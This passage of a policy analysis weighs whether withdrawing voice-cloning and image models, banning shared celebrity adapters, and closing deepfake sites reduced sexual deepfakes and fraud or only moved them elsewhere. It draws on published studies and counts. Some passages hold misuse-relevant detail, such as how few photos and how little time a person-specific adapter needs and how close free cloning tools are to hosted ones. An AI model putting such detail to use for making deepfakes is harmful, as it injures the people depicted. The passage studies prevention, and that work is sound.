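Microsoft left the smaller model up, so the VibeVoice case is not a test of how well a complete recall would have worked. No public count of misuse exists for the period before or after September 5. The withdrawal made the model less convenient to use and may have put off people who would have tried the demo or followed the official instructions, but the number of them who would have misused it is unknown.

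### Why a recall can't reach the copies

Banned pesticides gradually disappeared from Sri Lankan homes because farmers used them up. A model file doesn't run out, and one person's copy can supply everyone else.

If 1,000 people download a model before its developer withdraws it, and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting their copy, about ten copies will remain. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. Returning 99% of the containers of a banned pesticide would leave only 1% of the poison, but people could duplicate the ten remaining copies of the model to restore the whole supply.

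Eleven days was plenty of time for people to make copies. The smaller VibeVoice model is 5.4 gigabytes and takes about seven minutes to download on a 100-megabit connection. Files for making gun parts at home are hard to withdraw for the same reason, but a gun maker still needs materials and equipment for each weapon, while someone with a voice model can produce any number of recordings on the computer they already have.

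Copies become less useful with age because people move to newer models and an adapter works only with a compatible base model. A withdrawn file may matter less after a few years, but only because something better has replaced it.

### Preset voices instead of voice samples

Microsoft restricted its next speech model before releasing it on December 3, 2025. The real-time model starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after receiving text. That is fast enough for a scammer to use on a live phone call, so letting users clone a relative's voice would have been especially dangerous.

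Users choose from a set of voices that Microsoft has already converted into the numerical form the model uses, and they can't supply a recording of another speaker. Wiro, a company that hosts the model, lists 25 voices and offers no way to upload another. Anyone who needs a different voice has to ask Microsoft, so the release in effect combines open weights with gated access to cloning. Microsoft says it chose this design both to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to let the model start speaking sooner, so safety may not have been the deciding reason.

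Most legitimate users lose little from this restriction. The uses that PYMNTS lists for VibeVoice, such as turning textbooks into audio or drafting dialogue for games, need a convincing voice but rarely a particular person's. Patients who want their own voice back are an exception. In July 2026, Microsoft's official *VibeVoice* collection showed counts, probably of recent downloads, of 649,000 for the real-time model and 35,100 for the older one that accepts recordings. This suggests that plenty of people will use a model that can't clone, although the real-time model may also be more popular because it is smaller and faster.

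It is less clear how much harm the preset voices prevent. Like OpenAI's limits on voice cloning, they don't stop scams in which the victim doesn't know the supposed caller's voice. Anyone who wants to clone a voice can use the older model, which Microsoft still offers. Nobody seems to have published a test of how hard it would be for a skilled user to add a new voice to the real-time model.

### Filtered training data

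Image models provide better evidence on limits that developers build in before release. The British company Stability AI released the first version of its open image model, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. The training data included a lot of pornography, and users could easily switch off the model's filter. For version 2, released that November, the company removed adult content from the training data. It published no details about sexual content in the data for its next major model, SDXL, but Kamachee and colleagues think the company began including it again.

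The researchers searched Civitai for sexual images made with each version and for models that users had built on it. The last column is calculated from their ratios of sexual models to other models.

| Version | Search hits for sexual images | Models tagged as sexual | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | About 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 128 | 186 | About 930 |
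| SDXL | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | About 28,000 |

Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering and less sexual use, but accept that changes in design or taste may also have contributed. The last column suggests that version 2's general unpopularity explains much of the difference. Version 2 had about 99% fewer sexual models than version 1, but also about 99% fewer models of other kinds. The ratio of sexual to other models fell less, by about 60%, from 0.49 to 0.20.

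Filtering was probably one reason for version 2's unpopularity. Users complained that it was poor at sexual content, celebrities and artists' styles. Most of them could keep using version 1, whose files they already had. So filtering seems to have worked on version 2, but people who wanted sexual images used another model. These searches cover all sexual images, most of which may not depict real people, so we can't tell from them what happened to sexual deepfakes.

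Filtering doesn't always work, even on the model whose training data was filtered. Alibaba reported that it had screened all the training data for one of its open video models for sexual content, yet Kamachee and colleagues found that this model family accounted for 94% of the sexual videos they counted on Civitai. It also accounted for 91% of the other videos, so its dominance mostly reflects general popularity. But the screening didn't prevent sexual use, and Alibaba published too little about its method to explain why.

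### Making weights resist modification

Developers can also train a finished model to lose an ability, which researchers call unlearning. But if the weights are open, users can train the model further and teach it the ability again. Kamachee and colleagues describe most current unlearning methods as brittle, since unusual prompts or a small amount of retraining can partly undo them.

Some newer methods resist retraining for longer. In one cited experiment, an image model withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images and could still learn from harmless ones. That would stop some casual users, but it is a laboratory result, and a determined person could keep training or try another method. The experiment also concerned sexual content in general. To prevent cloning, a developer has to stop the model from learning a new face while leaving it able to learn other new subjects, which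 may be harder.

Kamachee and colleagues checked ten popular families of open video models and found that none of the developers reported using unlearning, protection against tampering or a staged release. None reported testing what their model could do after further training, although people usually adapt open models for sexual content by training them further. Some developers may have done more than they published, but only one replied when the researchers asked.

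### Models of real people on Civitai

Civitai's users share base models, adapters and the images they make with them. Two studies measured how many of its models imitated real people before the ban.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected records of 221,304 adapters published by January 2025. Of these, 33,804 (15.3%) carried a "person of interest" label, meaning they reproduced a particular real person. The researchers used language models to help identify 8,243 different people among the targets. This count excludes people for whom the models gave conflicting answers, so it probably misses those with little public profile.

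*Deepfakes on Demand*, a University of Oxford study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), counted 34,439 models with Civitai's "celebrity" tag, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. The two totals cover largely the same models under different labels, so adding them together would double-count.

Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labeled 2,083 models of real people from Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger and more general model-sharing site, and found that 96% depicted women. Some of the "celebrities" were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

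It is hard to tell how many of these models people used for sexual deepfakes. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its own pages, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that use. About 15% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", but only 0.2% "nude". A user could make thousands of images from one download, or none, and the images would be on the user's own computer. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that these sites can't provide statistics on how many sexual deepfakes people made.

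The download figures show how much most users depended on sharing. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded a celebrity model, so there were about 5,300 downloads per uploader. One account had uploaded 975 models. A ban on sharing can therefore affect many people who would not have made an adapter themselves.

However, making a model of a specific person is not very difficult. Hawkins and colleagues found guides that explained how to do it with about 20 photos, 15 minutes and a powerful consumer graphics card. A ban on shared models also offers little protection to someone whose classmate or former partner wants a sexual image of them, since ready-made models of private people rarely exist.

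### The ban and the race to save the models

In April 2025, Civitai stopped people from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The following month it banned models of real people altogether. Maiberg (2025) reported in 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that Civitai cited pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe. Maiberg expected the ban to significantly hamper the production of nonconsensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

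Users were already organizing to save the models when Civitai signaled that its rules would change. Their effort intensified after Civitai announced the ban and said the original uploaders would have "a short period of time" before removal. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

Advance notice of a ban is fair to people who have broken no rule and want to keep their own work. When a government bans a pesticide, notice also gives farmers the time they need to find a replacement. But when the ban covers files, other people can use that time to make copies that will outlast it.

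Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* notes that several Hugging Face executives had publicly called for an end to nonconsensual deepfake pornography. But some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

### How many models moved

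Civitai does not appear to have published how many models it removed, so the share that moved has to be estimated. If the ban covered the 33,804 adapters that Wagner and Cetinic counted in January, the 5,000 that moved would be about 15% of them. Users were uploading almost 2,400 celebrity models a month in late 2024. At that rate there would have been about 46,000 by late May, lowering the share to about 11%.

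This does not mean that the ban eliminated 85% to 89% of the supply. The 5,000 are only the models that reporters found on one site, and others may be in private collections or on other sites. Celebrity models were downloaded about 430 times each on average, so copies of nearly all of them probably still exist.

The models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face may also have been the most popular. The 100 most popular celebrity models made up only 0.3% of the total but almost 10% of downloads. If users moved the popular models first, the 5,000 could have met much more than 15% of the demand. Comparing their downloads on Hugging Face with their earlier downloads on Civitai would help settle this, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

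*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a broader study, provides further evidence that models survive removal. On eight sites, it found 23,947 image models whose creators advertised them for uses that major model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict, including pornography, copying protected characters and imitating real people. Of the 8,318 listed in one archive, 997 (12%) had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive. The 12% is not the share of removed models that survived, because the researchers could not count removed models that left no trace.

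Wang and colleagues also found that the archive gained nearly four-fifths of the harmful models it added in April 2025 on a single day, April 24, one day after Civitai's first rule change. They describe this as a migration, but the archive collects models from other sites, so a few people or an automated process could have copied models whose creators never left Civitai. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the ban on models of real people, which came only in late May.

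By May 2026, Wang and colleagues had found 935 models of real people across all eight sites, compared with more than 30,000 on Civitai alone before the ban. But they searched for terms connected with prohibited uses, so they would have missed a model whose page gave only a person's name. The true number available is probably lower than before the ban, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

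### Withdrawing, hiding and withholding

A takedown blocks more harmful uses if the remaining copies are hard to find. In the formula from the first section, r is the share of harmful uses that a restriction blocks. For a withdrawn model, r depends on c, the share of future harmful uses by people who already have the files, and f, the share of everyone else's harmful uses that would go ahead because they find a copy.

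**r = (1 − c) × (1 − f)**

The values in this table are invented, but they illustrate how much timing and ease of access matter.

| Situation | c | f | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick withdrawal, copies easy to find | 20% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Slow withdrawal, copies easy to find | 60% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Quick withdrawal, copies hard to find | 20% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Model never released | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Withdrawing the files from their official page may do little to stop a tool's heaviest users, since they are likely to have saved a copy. So c may be high even if few people downloaded the model. Acting quickly helps, but in the VibeVoice case even a response within two weeks was too late to prevent copying.

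**Removing copies from search and easy hosting** lowers f. It can stop a teenager who would otherwise find a model in a few minutes, though not someone with the right contacts. Kamachee and colleagues compare this with online piracy, citing a finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find the material. This supports the idea that inconvenience changes behavior, but the size of the effect may differ for deepfakes. Someone seeking a sexual deepfake can't buy a legal version instead, as someone seeking a pirated film can, and so may search for longer.

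Hosting sites might be able to remove many copies at once. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived files to only 424 accounts. They propose that sites share digital fingerprints of banned models, so that when one site removes a file, the others can block it. This would work best for exact copies. Sites would have to agree on what to ban, and a site that exists to preserve deleted models has little reason to cooperate.

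**Never releasing a model**, or releasing it without a dangerous ability, is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on finding copies. But an r of 1 applies only to that model, and people may switch to another, as Stable Diffusion users could when version 2 disappointed them. Withholding a model also keeps it from researchers and others who need to run it on their own computers, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that open models have important benefits.

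They recommend a staged release for developers who can afford one. A company first offers the model on its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only after fixing the problems it finds. Microsoft discovered misuse of VibeVoice within 11 days, so a few weeks of hosted testing might have revealed the problem while the company could still switch the model off. A hosted trial would miss people who behave well while the company is watching, and would be harder for a university laboratory than for Microsoft.

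## The closure of MrDeepfakes

Another way to limit sexual deepfakes is to close the sites where people share them, since someone who keeps a banned model still needs somewhere to post the results if they want an audience. MrDeepfakes was the biggest deepfake porn site, according to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*. It shut down in May 2025, and researchers then measured whether activity rose on other sites. The case concerns sharing rather than access to cloning models, but it is a direct statistical test of displacement for sexual deepfakes.

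MrDeepfakes was itself a product of displacement by place, since it launched a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum. Its users uploaded fake sexual images and videos, particularly of celebrities, though NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) mentions several targets who were not public figures.

### A new law and a lost supplier

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is an American federal law that makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone, real or synthetic, without their consent. For a synthetic image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The law also requires platforms to remove such images when a victim asks.

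The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in February 2025, and the House passed it on April 28. President Trump had already said he would sign it, so after the House vote users could expect it to become law. The criminal part took effect when Trump signed the bill on May 19, 2025, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Platforms had another year to prepare for the removal duties.

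MrDeepfakes closed on May 5, a week after the House vote. In a homepage notice, the site attributed the closure to lost data and the permanent loss of a "critical service provider", and said it would not relaunch. It did not name the provider or explain why the provider had left. The vote may have prompted the decision, but so may an investigation of the site by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the German magazine Der Spiegel and the research group Bellingcat. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) mentions only the investigation. We therefore can't attribute the closure to the Act, but we can still ask where the users went.

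### How the researchers measured displacement

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) studied three other sites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. They did not name two of the sites, to avoid sending them visitors.

- **Site A** is a forum with a section for fakes, in which most threads concern one particular person.
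- **Site B** is an image-sharing site whose users put their posts into categories such as "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".
- **4chan** is an anonymous message board. On its Adult Requests board, people asked others to find or make sexual images for them.

The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and judged 86.1% to be requests for sexual deepfakes. Users often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

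For each deepfake section, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built a synthetic control from other sexual subforums on the same site, weighted to match the section's weekly activity before the House vote as closely as possible. They treated any later gap between the section and its control as the combined effect of the vote and the closure. The method can't separate the two events because they were only a week apart.

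To judge whether a gap was unusual, they divided the average squared gap after the vote by the average before it. They repeated the calculation for every other subforum, as if the vote had affected that subforum instead, and ranked the results. The p-value is the affected subforum's rank divided by the number of subforums compared. Ranking first out of 50 gives a p-value of 0.02, the lowest possible in that comparison.

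| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap after the vote | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A, fakes | New contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
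| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

A "new contributor" is anyone who had not posted for two months, so the term includes people returning after a break.

The rise on site A equals about half of the section's average weekly posts over the whole period. The 4chan figure is larger, but it includes replies as well as requests. The board had about 12 posts per thread, so 3,294 extra posts a week would mean roughly 280 extra threads. About 240 of those would be requests for sexual deepfakes if the usual proportion held.

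The 4chan result is also the weakest statistically. Its p-value was 0.100, the lowest possible with ten boards in the comparison. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count it as significant for that reason, though it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The test shows only that this board departed further from its control than the other nine did from theirs.

The AI-generated category, which rose on site B, is a poor measure of sexual deepfakes because its images may show people who don't exist. The "Fakes" category, which is for images altered to look like someone else, did not change significantly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro accept that people could have started avoiding the "Fakes" and "Celebrities" labels, so some users may only have relabeled their posts. Celebrity posts fell by 65 a week, which is more than half the size of the rise in AI-generated posts. We can't subtract one number from the other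 because a post can belong to several categories, but site B adds little to the case for displacement.

### Did the activity move or grow?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly displaced activity, but they estimated only how much activity the closure added elsewhere. To establish that conclusion, they would also need to estimate how much activity disappeared with MrDeepfakes and subtract it to find the net change.

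A rough calculation suggests that movement from MrDeepfakes can't explain most of the rise. Earlier researchers counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 130 a week over the site's seven years. The rise on site A alone was more than five times as large. The earlier count found only 1,880 people who had ever contributed to MrDeepfakes, while site A gained about 2,560 new contributors in the 23 weeks after the vote.

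These comparisons have weaknesses. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier in its last months than on average, and one of its videos may have taken as much work as many image posts. Some of its viewers may also have posted for the first time on site A. Still, movement from MrDeepfakes alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold replacement, so something else was probably increasing the number of deepfakes on site A.

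Better and cheaper image tools may also have affected posting. They would increase it in a section for fakes but not in one for, say, professional models, so the synthetic control, which is a mix of subforums, would miss their effect. Site A's fakes section was also either new or growing fast, since nearly three-quarters of all its posts date from the study period. More settled subforums are a doubtful guide to how posting there would have changed without the closure.

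These figures therefore fit very different effects. The closure may have sent most of its contributors to site A, where they were a small part of a larger boom, or it may have permanently removed 130 posts a week while an unrelated boom continued elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also describe "clear net growth", because each of the three sites had more activity in a year than MrDeepfakes had in its lifetime. That comparison shows that the other sites were bigger, but not what the closure changed.

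The number of viewers matters too. MrDeepfakes was the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes, so many visitors probably found it without knowing of any other site. Contributors are more committed than viewers and more likely to look for a replacement. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that the growth in posting is a lower bound on the growth in total engagement, but viewing could have fallen while posting rose. Weekly traffic for MrDeepfakes and its rivals, before and after May 5, would help show whether it did.

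The study gives firmer evidence against deterrence. If the vote had frightened many users, activity in the deepfake sections should have fallen below the controls, but it stayed below them for long only in site B's celebrity category. A boom could have hidden a small deterrent effect, but not a large one. Some users were paying attention to the law. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reproduces a 4chan comment from August 2025 in which a user compared the Act with British law and concluded that AI pornography of celebrities was still legal in Britain.

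### Problems with the timing

Activity on site A began to diverge from its control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. MrDeepfakes had not yet closed, so users can't have been reacting to its closure. They may have been anticipating the Act, or responding to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required platforms to complete a risk assessment by March 16.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with March 16 as the starting date. The average gap in posts barely changed, rising from 737 to 763 a week, but the ratio of squared gaps after and before the starting date rose from 79 to 635, so the control had matched site A's section closely until mid-March and then diverged from it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the check as a sign that the main result is robust. It confirms that posting increased, but it weakens the link to the events of April and May.

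An incident took all of 4chan offline from April 14 to April 25, three days before the vote. The requests board and its control were both still recovering until about May 19. The requests board was less active than its control before the outage and more active afterwards. Perhaps people looking for deepfakes came back sooner than people looking for other things, although that wouldn't easily explain a gap that lasted until September. Maiberg reported another shock in the same period, Civitai's ban on models of real people, which could have led people who lost a ready-made model to ask strangers for images instead.

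The study also ended almost eight months before the Act's removal duties began. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that any of the three sites was removing deepfakes because of the law. Their results show how users responded to a vote, a closure and a new criminal offense, but not what happens when platforms have to delete images.

### Since the removal duties began

Users on 4chan were still asking for sexual deepfakes ten months after MrDeepfakes closed. Oehmig (2026), in *High risk, small platforms*, found these requests in a study of 7,616 posts from December 2025 to March 2026, the winter before the duties took effect.

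The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duties on May 19, 2026, and opened a website where victims can report platforms that don't comply. It also warned 12 companies offering undressing tools that they appeared to have no way for victims to request removal. Each violation can cost a company up to $53,088, according to the FTC.

Police and prosecutors also started to use the criminal part of the Act:

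- In May, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two people with posting thousands of fake images and videos, as US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* describes. Some of the victims were the defendants' acquaintances.
- In June, federal agents seized two domains, the first seizure under the Act. US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* also reports an arrest in France. French investigators counted 200,000 accounts and 4 million monthly views, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).
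- In September, a court sentenced the first person convicted under the Act to 15 years in prison, for crimes that also included threats and real images. The same month, Manhattan's district attorney seized 12 more sites under state law. Cole reports that they showed about 1,200 people.

The only activity data from this period concern 4chan, which abruptly closed its Adult Requests board in May 2026. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the removal duties contributed to the closure. In *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful content online, looked for displacement to the site's Technology board. It found more than 36,000 posts there between May 20 and September 8 that contained at least one of 41 terms for AI image-making. The daily number rose in late June and spiked in early August.

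Much of this discussion was innocent, and the analysis gives no count from before the closure. The discussion averaged about 2,250 posts a week, while the Adult Requests board had received about 10,000 a week during the earlier study. Even if displaced users had written all of the new posts, they would have replaced less than a quarter of the lost activity. Other users may have moved to different sites or private chats, where Open Measures would not have detected them.

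People also went from asking others to make images on the old board to sharing guides on the Technology board for making images on their own computers. Some replies there made clear that the writers wanted sexual images of real people. We might expect this kind of displacement because the Act punishes publishing such an image but not making one in private. An image that stays on one computer usually does less harm than one on a public board, which would lower h, the relative harm of the substitute. But people who learn to make deepfakes no longer depend on a board that an owner can close, and they can still send the results to a victim or to classmates.

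Some users may also be choosing images that the law doesn't cover. In August 2026, 404 Media reported that slightly altered pictures of women were spreading on X. The edits put the women in more revealing clothes or changed their bodies, often without full nudity. No count shows whether these pictures replaced more explicit ones.

The seizures of June and September could provide a better test than the closure of MrDeepfakes. They have clear dates three months apart, and police may hold traffic records for the seized sites. If so, researchers could compare the visits those sites lost with any increase at rival sites, which the 2025 study did not do.

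### How long other shutdowns lasted

In 2018, two large sites for sex advertising closed within two weeks of Congress passing FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, which found that advertisements and visits to offshore sites rose significantly within months. The study also found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Research on MrDeepfakes has not yet measured effects beyond websites in this way. Calls to victims' helplines could be one measure, although publicity about a new law might also encourage more victims to call.

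The disruption of Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum, was shorter. In late 2022, several technology companies cut off services to it over a period of months. The forum had intermittent outages for several weeks, and some of its activity moved to Telegram and to domains it had abandoned. Once the people campaigning against it lost interest, the main domain came back and users quickly returned.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite research on an international operation against attack-for-hire services, which flood a website with traffic for a fee. They present these services as another example of resilience but don't say how long the operation disrupted them.

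MrDeepfakes appears to have stayed closed for more than a year, much longer than Kiwi Farms did. MrDeepfakes lost its data, which probably explains much of the difference. Kiwi Farms could move its archive to a new supplier, but anyone reviving MrDeepfakes would have had to rebuild its collection. Any disruption on the other sites was brief. Posts in site B's AI category dipped slightly until mid-June, about six weeks after the closure, and then rose sharply. The requests board on 4chan overtook its control soon after the vote and stayed ahead for the rest of the study.

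Many other sites could lose a supplier in the same way. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) describes a search in February and March 2026 that found 88 sites actively hosting nonconsensual intimate images. The researchers named five dominant providers: Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton. If these companies acted together, they could disrupt many sites at once. *It Takes a Forum* concludes that action by one platform is necessary but not enough unless other providers coordinate with it.

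Some of these services are easier to withdraw than others. A company can stop hosting a site or registering its domain, though the site may find another supplier. WordPress told Cole that its software is open source and that it has no control over independently hosted sites that use it. Hany Farid, one of the researchers, replied that WordPress.com does host websites. That service can close an account, but anyone can keep running a copy of the software, just as they can keep running a downloaded model.

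## Which conditions for successful restriction hold for cloning tools

Across these cases, five conditions seem to separate the restrictions that reduced harm from those that mostly moved it.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed | Effect in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The substitute is less harmful | Sri Lankans who took less toxic pesticides after the bans | Canadians who may have switched from guns to hanging | Lowers h |
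| Many users act on impulse or lack skill | People in brief suicidal crises when British gas became safe | Customers who left one pesticide shop and bought from another | Lowers s |
| Supply passes through few points | British gas suppliers | Bangladesh's thousands of acid sellers | Raises r |
| Stocks run down | Banned pesticides in farmers' homes | Image models copied from Civitai | Raises r over time |
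| Lawful users have a cheap replacement | Sri Lankan farmers who lost a few products at a time | The same farmers when all imports stopped in 2021 | None, but the restriction is more likely to last |

These conditions are an untested guide, drawn in hindsight from a small number of cases. A restriction doesn't need to meet all of them. Sri Lanka's pesticide bans at first saved lives mainly because people switched to less deadly substitutes. The usual substitute for a cloning tool is another cloning tool, so the effect of a restriction depends heavily on how far the free tools lag behind the hosted ones.

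### How good the free tools are

In November 2026 the American company Zyphra released ZONOS3-Mini, a voice cloning model that anyone can download. In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) compared it with three hosted services in English, German, Spanish and Chinese. Software scored each clone's resemblance to the speaker from 0 to 100, and speech recognition software counted the words that came out wrong.

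| System | Access | Likeness, clean speech | Likeness, everyday recordings | Word errors, clean speech | Word errors, everyday recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZONOS3-Mini | Free download | 83.1 | 77.5 | 2.55% | 5.00% |
| ElevenLabs v4 | Hosted | 82.9 | not given | 2.07% | 2.97% |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | Hosted | 85.0 | 76.4 | 2.49% | 3.30% |
| Inworld TTS 2 | Hosted | 71.5 | 61.4 | 2.42% | 3.89% |

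The free model matches two of the services on likeness and is much better than the third. It makes more mistakes when the sample is an everyday recording, but someone preparing a recorded message can regenerate it until the words are right.

The likeness scores need some caution because Zyphra trained the model partly to score well on the similarity software it later used for the test. That training raised the score on everyday recordings from 74.0 to 77.3 across all the languages tested, so it could account for the model's small lead over Cartesia. On clean speech, genuine recordings of the same speaker scored only 70.7, well below the clones. The scores therefore seem to reflect similarity to a particular clip as well as to a person. Playing the clones to the speakers' relatives would better test how well the clones deceive people.

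Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* rates models by having listeners vote on which of two samples sounds more natural. It covers the services' stock voices rather than clones. Of its 92 models, 15 have open weights. The best of these, released in March 2026, is rated 1,123 and the overall leader 1,229, which implies that listeners would prefer the leader about 65% of the time. Every hosted model rated above the best open one was released in October 2025 or later, so by this measure open models are about five months behind.

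A fraudster needs a voice that is good enough, not the best one available. Multilingual v2, which ElevenLabs released five months before the Biden robocall, has a rating of 1,097. The best free model now sounds at least as natural as Multilingual v2.

Paid cloning tools cost little more than free ones. On the leaderboard, ElevenLabs' newest model costs $100 per million characters and the top-ranked model costs $10. A minute of speech takes roughly 900 characters, so it costs about one to nine cents. A free model attracts criminals mainly because no company can check or log their requests.

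The difference in skill is also shrinking. The smallest version of ZONOS3-Mini is 0.66 gigabytes, and Zyphra has released software that runs the model in a web browser. On a recent phone or laptop, it produces speech in real time, starting in less than a second.

Developers created some of the remaining gap deliberately. In March 2026 the French company Mistral published a speech model that can imitate a voice from three seconds of audio. In *Voxtral TTS* (2026), listeners preferred its clones to those of an older ElevenLabs model in 68.4% of comparisons. But people who download the model can't make those clones, because the public files lack the encoder that converts a recording into a form the model can use, according to vLLM's guide to running it, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* notes that custom voices are available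 only through Mistral's platform. *Voxtral TTS* describes the encoder's design in detail, which would help anyone who tried to train a replacement.

For images, hosted models still lead on general editing. In *From Evaluation to Evolution*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems on 2,740 editing tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored highest on editing single photos, at 4.076 out of 5. They also showed that extra training can quickly repair an open model, raising FLUX.2 [dev] from 1.083 to 3.517 on five kinds of edit they selected for improvement.

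General quality matters less for sexual deepfakes, since a weaker model that complies is more useful to an abuser than a better one that refuses. Kamachee and colleagues compare two image models from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, with filters, and the researchers know of no large-scale use of it for sexual images of particular people. Stable Diffusion, which came out four months later with open weights, became the main tool for making such images. This does not prove that DALL-E 2's controls worked, because a company can miss misuse or keep it quiet. Hosted models with weak controls can also do enormous harm, as Grok later did.

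So for a person who moves from a hosted voice service to a good free model, h is probably close to 1. The scores don't give an exact value, because a clone with 98% of the likeness score doesn't necessarily do 98% of the harm.

### Pupils and abusive partners

The number of people who would make that move depends on who they are. The table applies the four conditions that concern offenders, and its entries are judgments rather than measurements.

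| Condition | Pupil targeting a classmate | Abusive partner | Organized fraud group | Political operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less harmful substitute | Yes, if similar apps are hard to find | Often not, because threats and real images remain | Unknown for calls without a clone | Sometimes, but misleading edits of real footage remain |
| Impulse or little skill | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
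| Few points of supply | Partly, through app stores, search and payments | Partly, as for pupils | No | No |
| Stocks run down | Only for hosted tools | Only for hosted tools | No | No, but a delay past election day may be enough |

Pupils are the users who most resemble the people means restriction has helped before. According to *It Takes a Forum*, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported cases since 2023 in which students used AI to make sexual images of classmates. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes growing involvement by underage offenders and a chat room with more than 220,000 participants, where a bot could turn a woman's photo into a sexual deepfake in five to seven seconds. That leaves almost no time to reconsider. Training an adapter instead takes a set of photos, a suitable computer and some patience, so many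 pupils would presumably give up.

Asking a stranger to make the image rarely works, at least in public. *It Takes a Forum* examined 282,154 comments from a 4chan thread about sexual deepfakes, posted between June and November 2025. Only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image (0.4%) received one. Some people may have received images in private chats, and the rate for classmates could differ because most requests with a known target concerned celebrities. Still, a pupil who loses access to an app can't count on getting the image from a forum instead.

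Users are more likely to switch to another app. The same study found 54 commercial undressing apps mentioned on six Reddit forums. Two-thirds of the posts that mentioned one included a referral link, which typically earns the poster free credits. When one app stopped working, users recommended others in the same discussion. Closing a single app will therefore achieve little. But after the most frequently mentioned app changed its terms to let the company cancel users' credits, mentions of it fell sharply. App stores, search engines and payment companies could make the whole group of apps harder to find.

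Some people do learn the skill. On the 4chan thread, 172 users with a persistent name posted deepfakes. Of these, 71 had first taken part in some other way, and 40 of those 71 had earlier contact with users who teach others. This fits the idea that skill is still a barrier for beginners, and suggests that removing tutorials might delay them. But it doesn't prove that the teaching made the difference, because the researchers don't report how many people had the same contact and never made a deepfake. Users with persistent names also wrote only about 4% of the comments.

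An abusive partner is harder to stop. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes sexual deepfakes as an increasingly common tool of intimate partner abuse, which disproportionately affects women. A partner usually has plenty of photos of the victim and may stay motivated for months or years.

A partner who loses access to a cloning tool may also share real intimate images, if they have them, or turn to threats and stalking, which could do as much harm as the deepfake or more. But some partners probably make deepfakes in the first anger after a separation. A delay in getting the tool could prevent those cases, much as a waiting period for buying a gun can prevent impulsive violence.

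### Fraud groups and political operations

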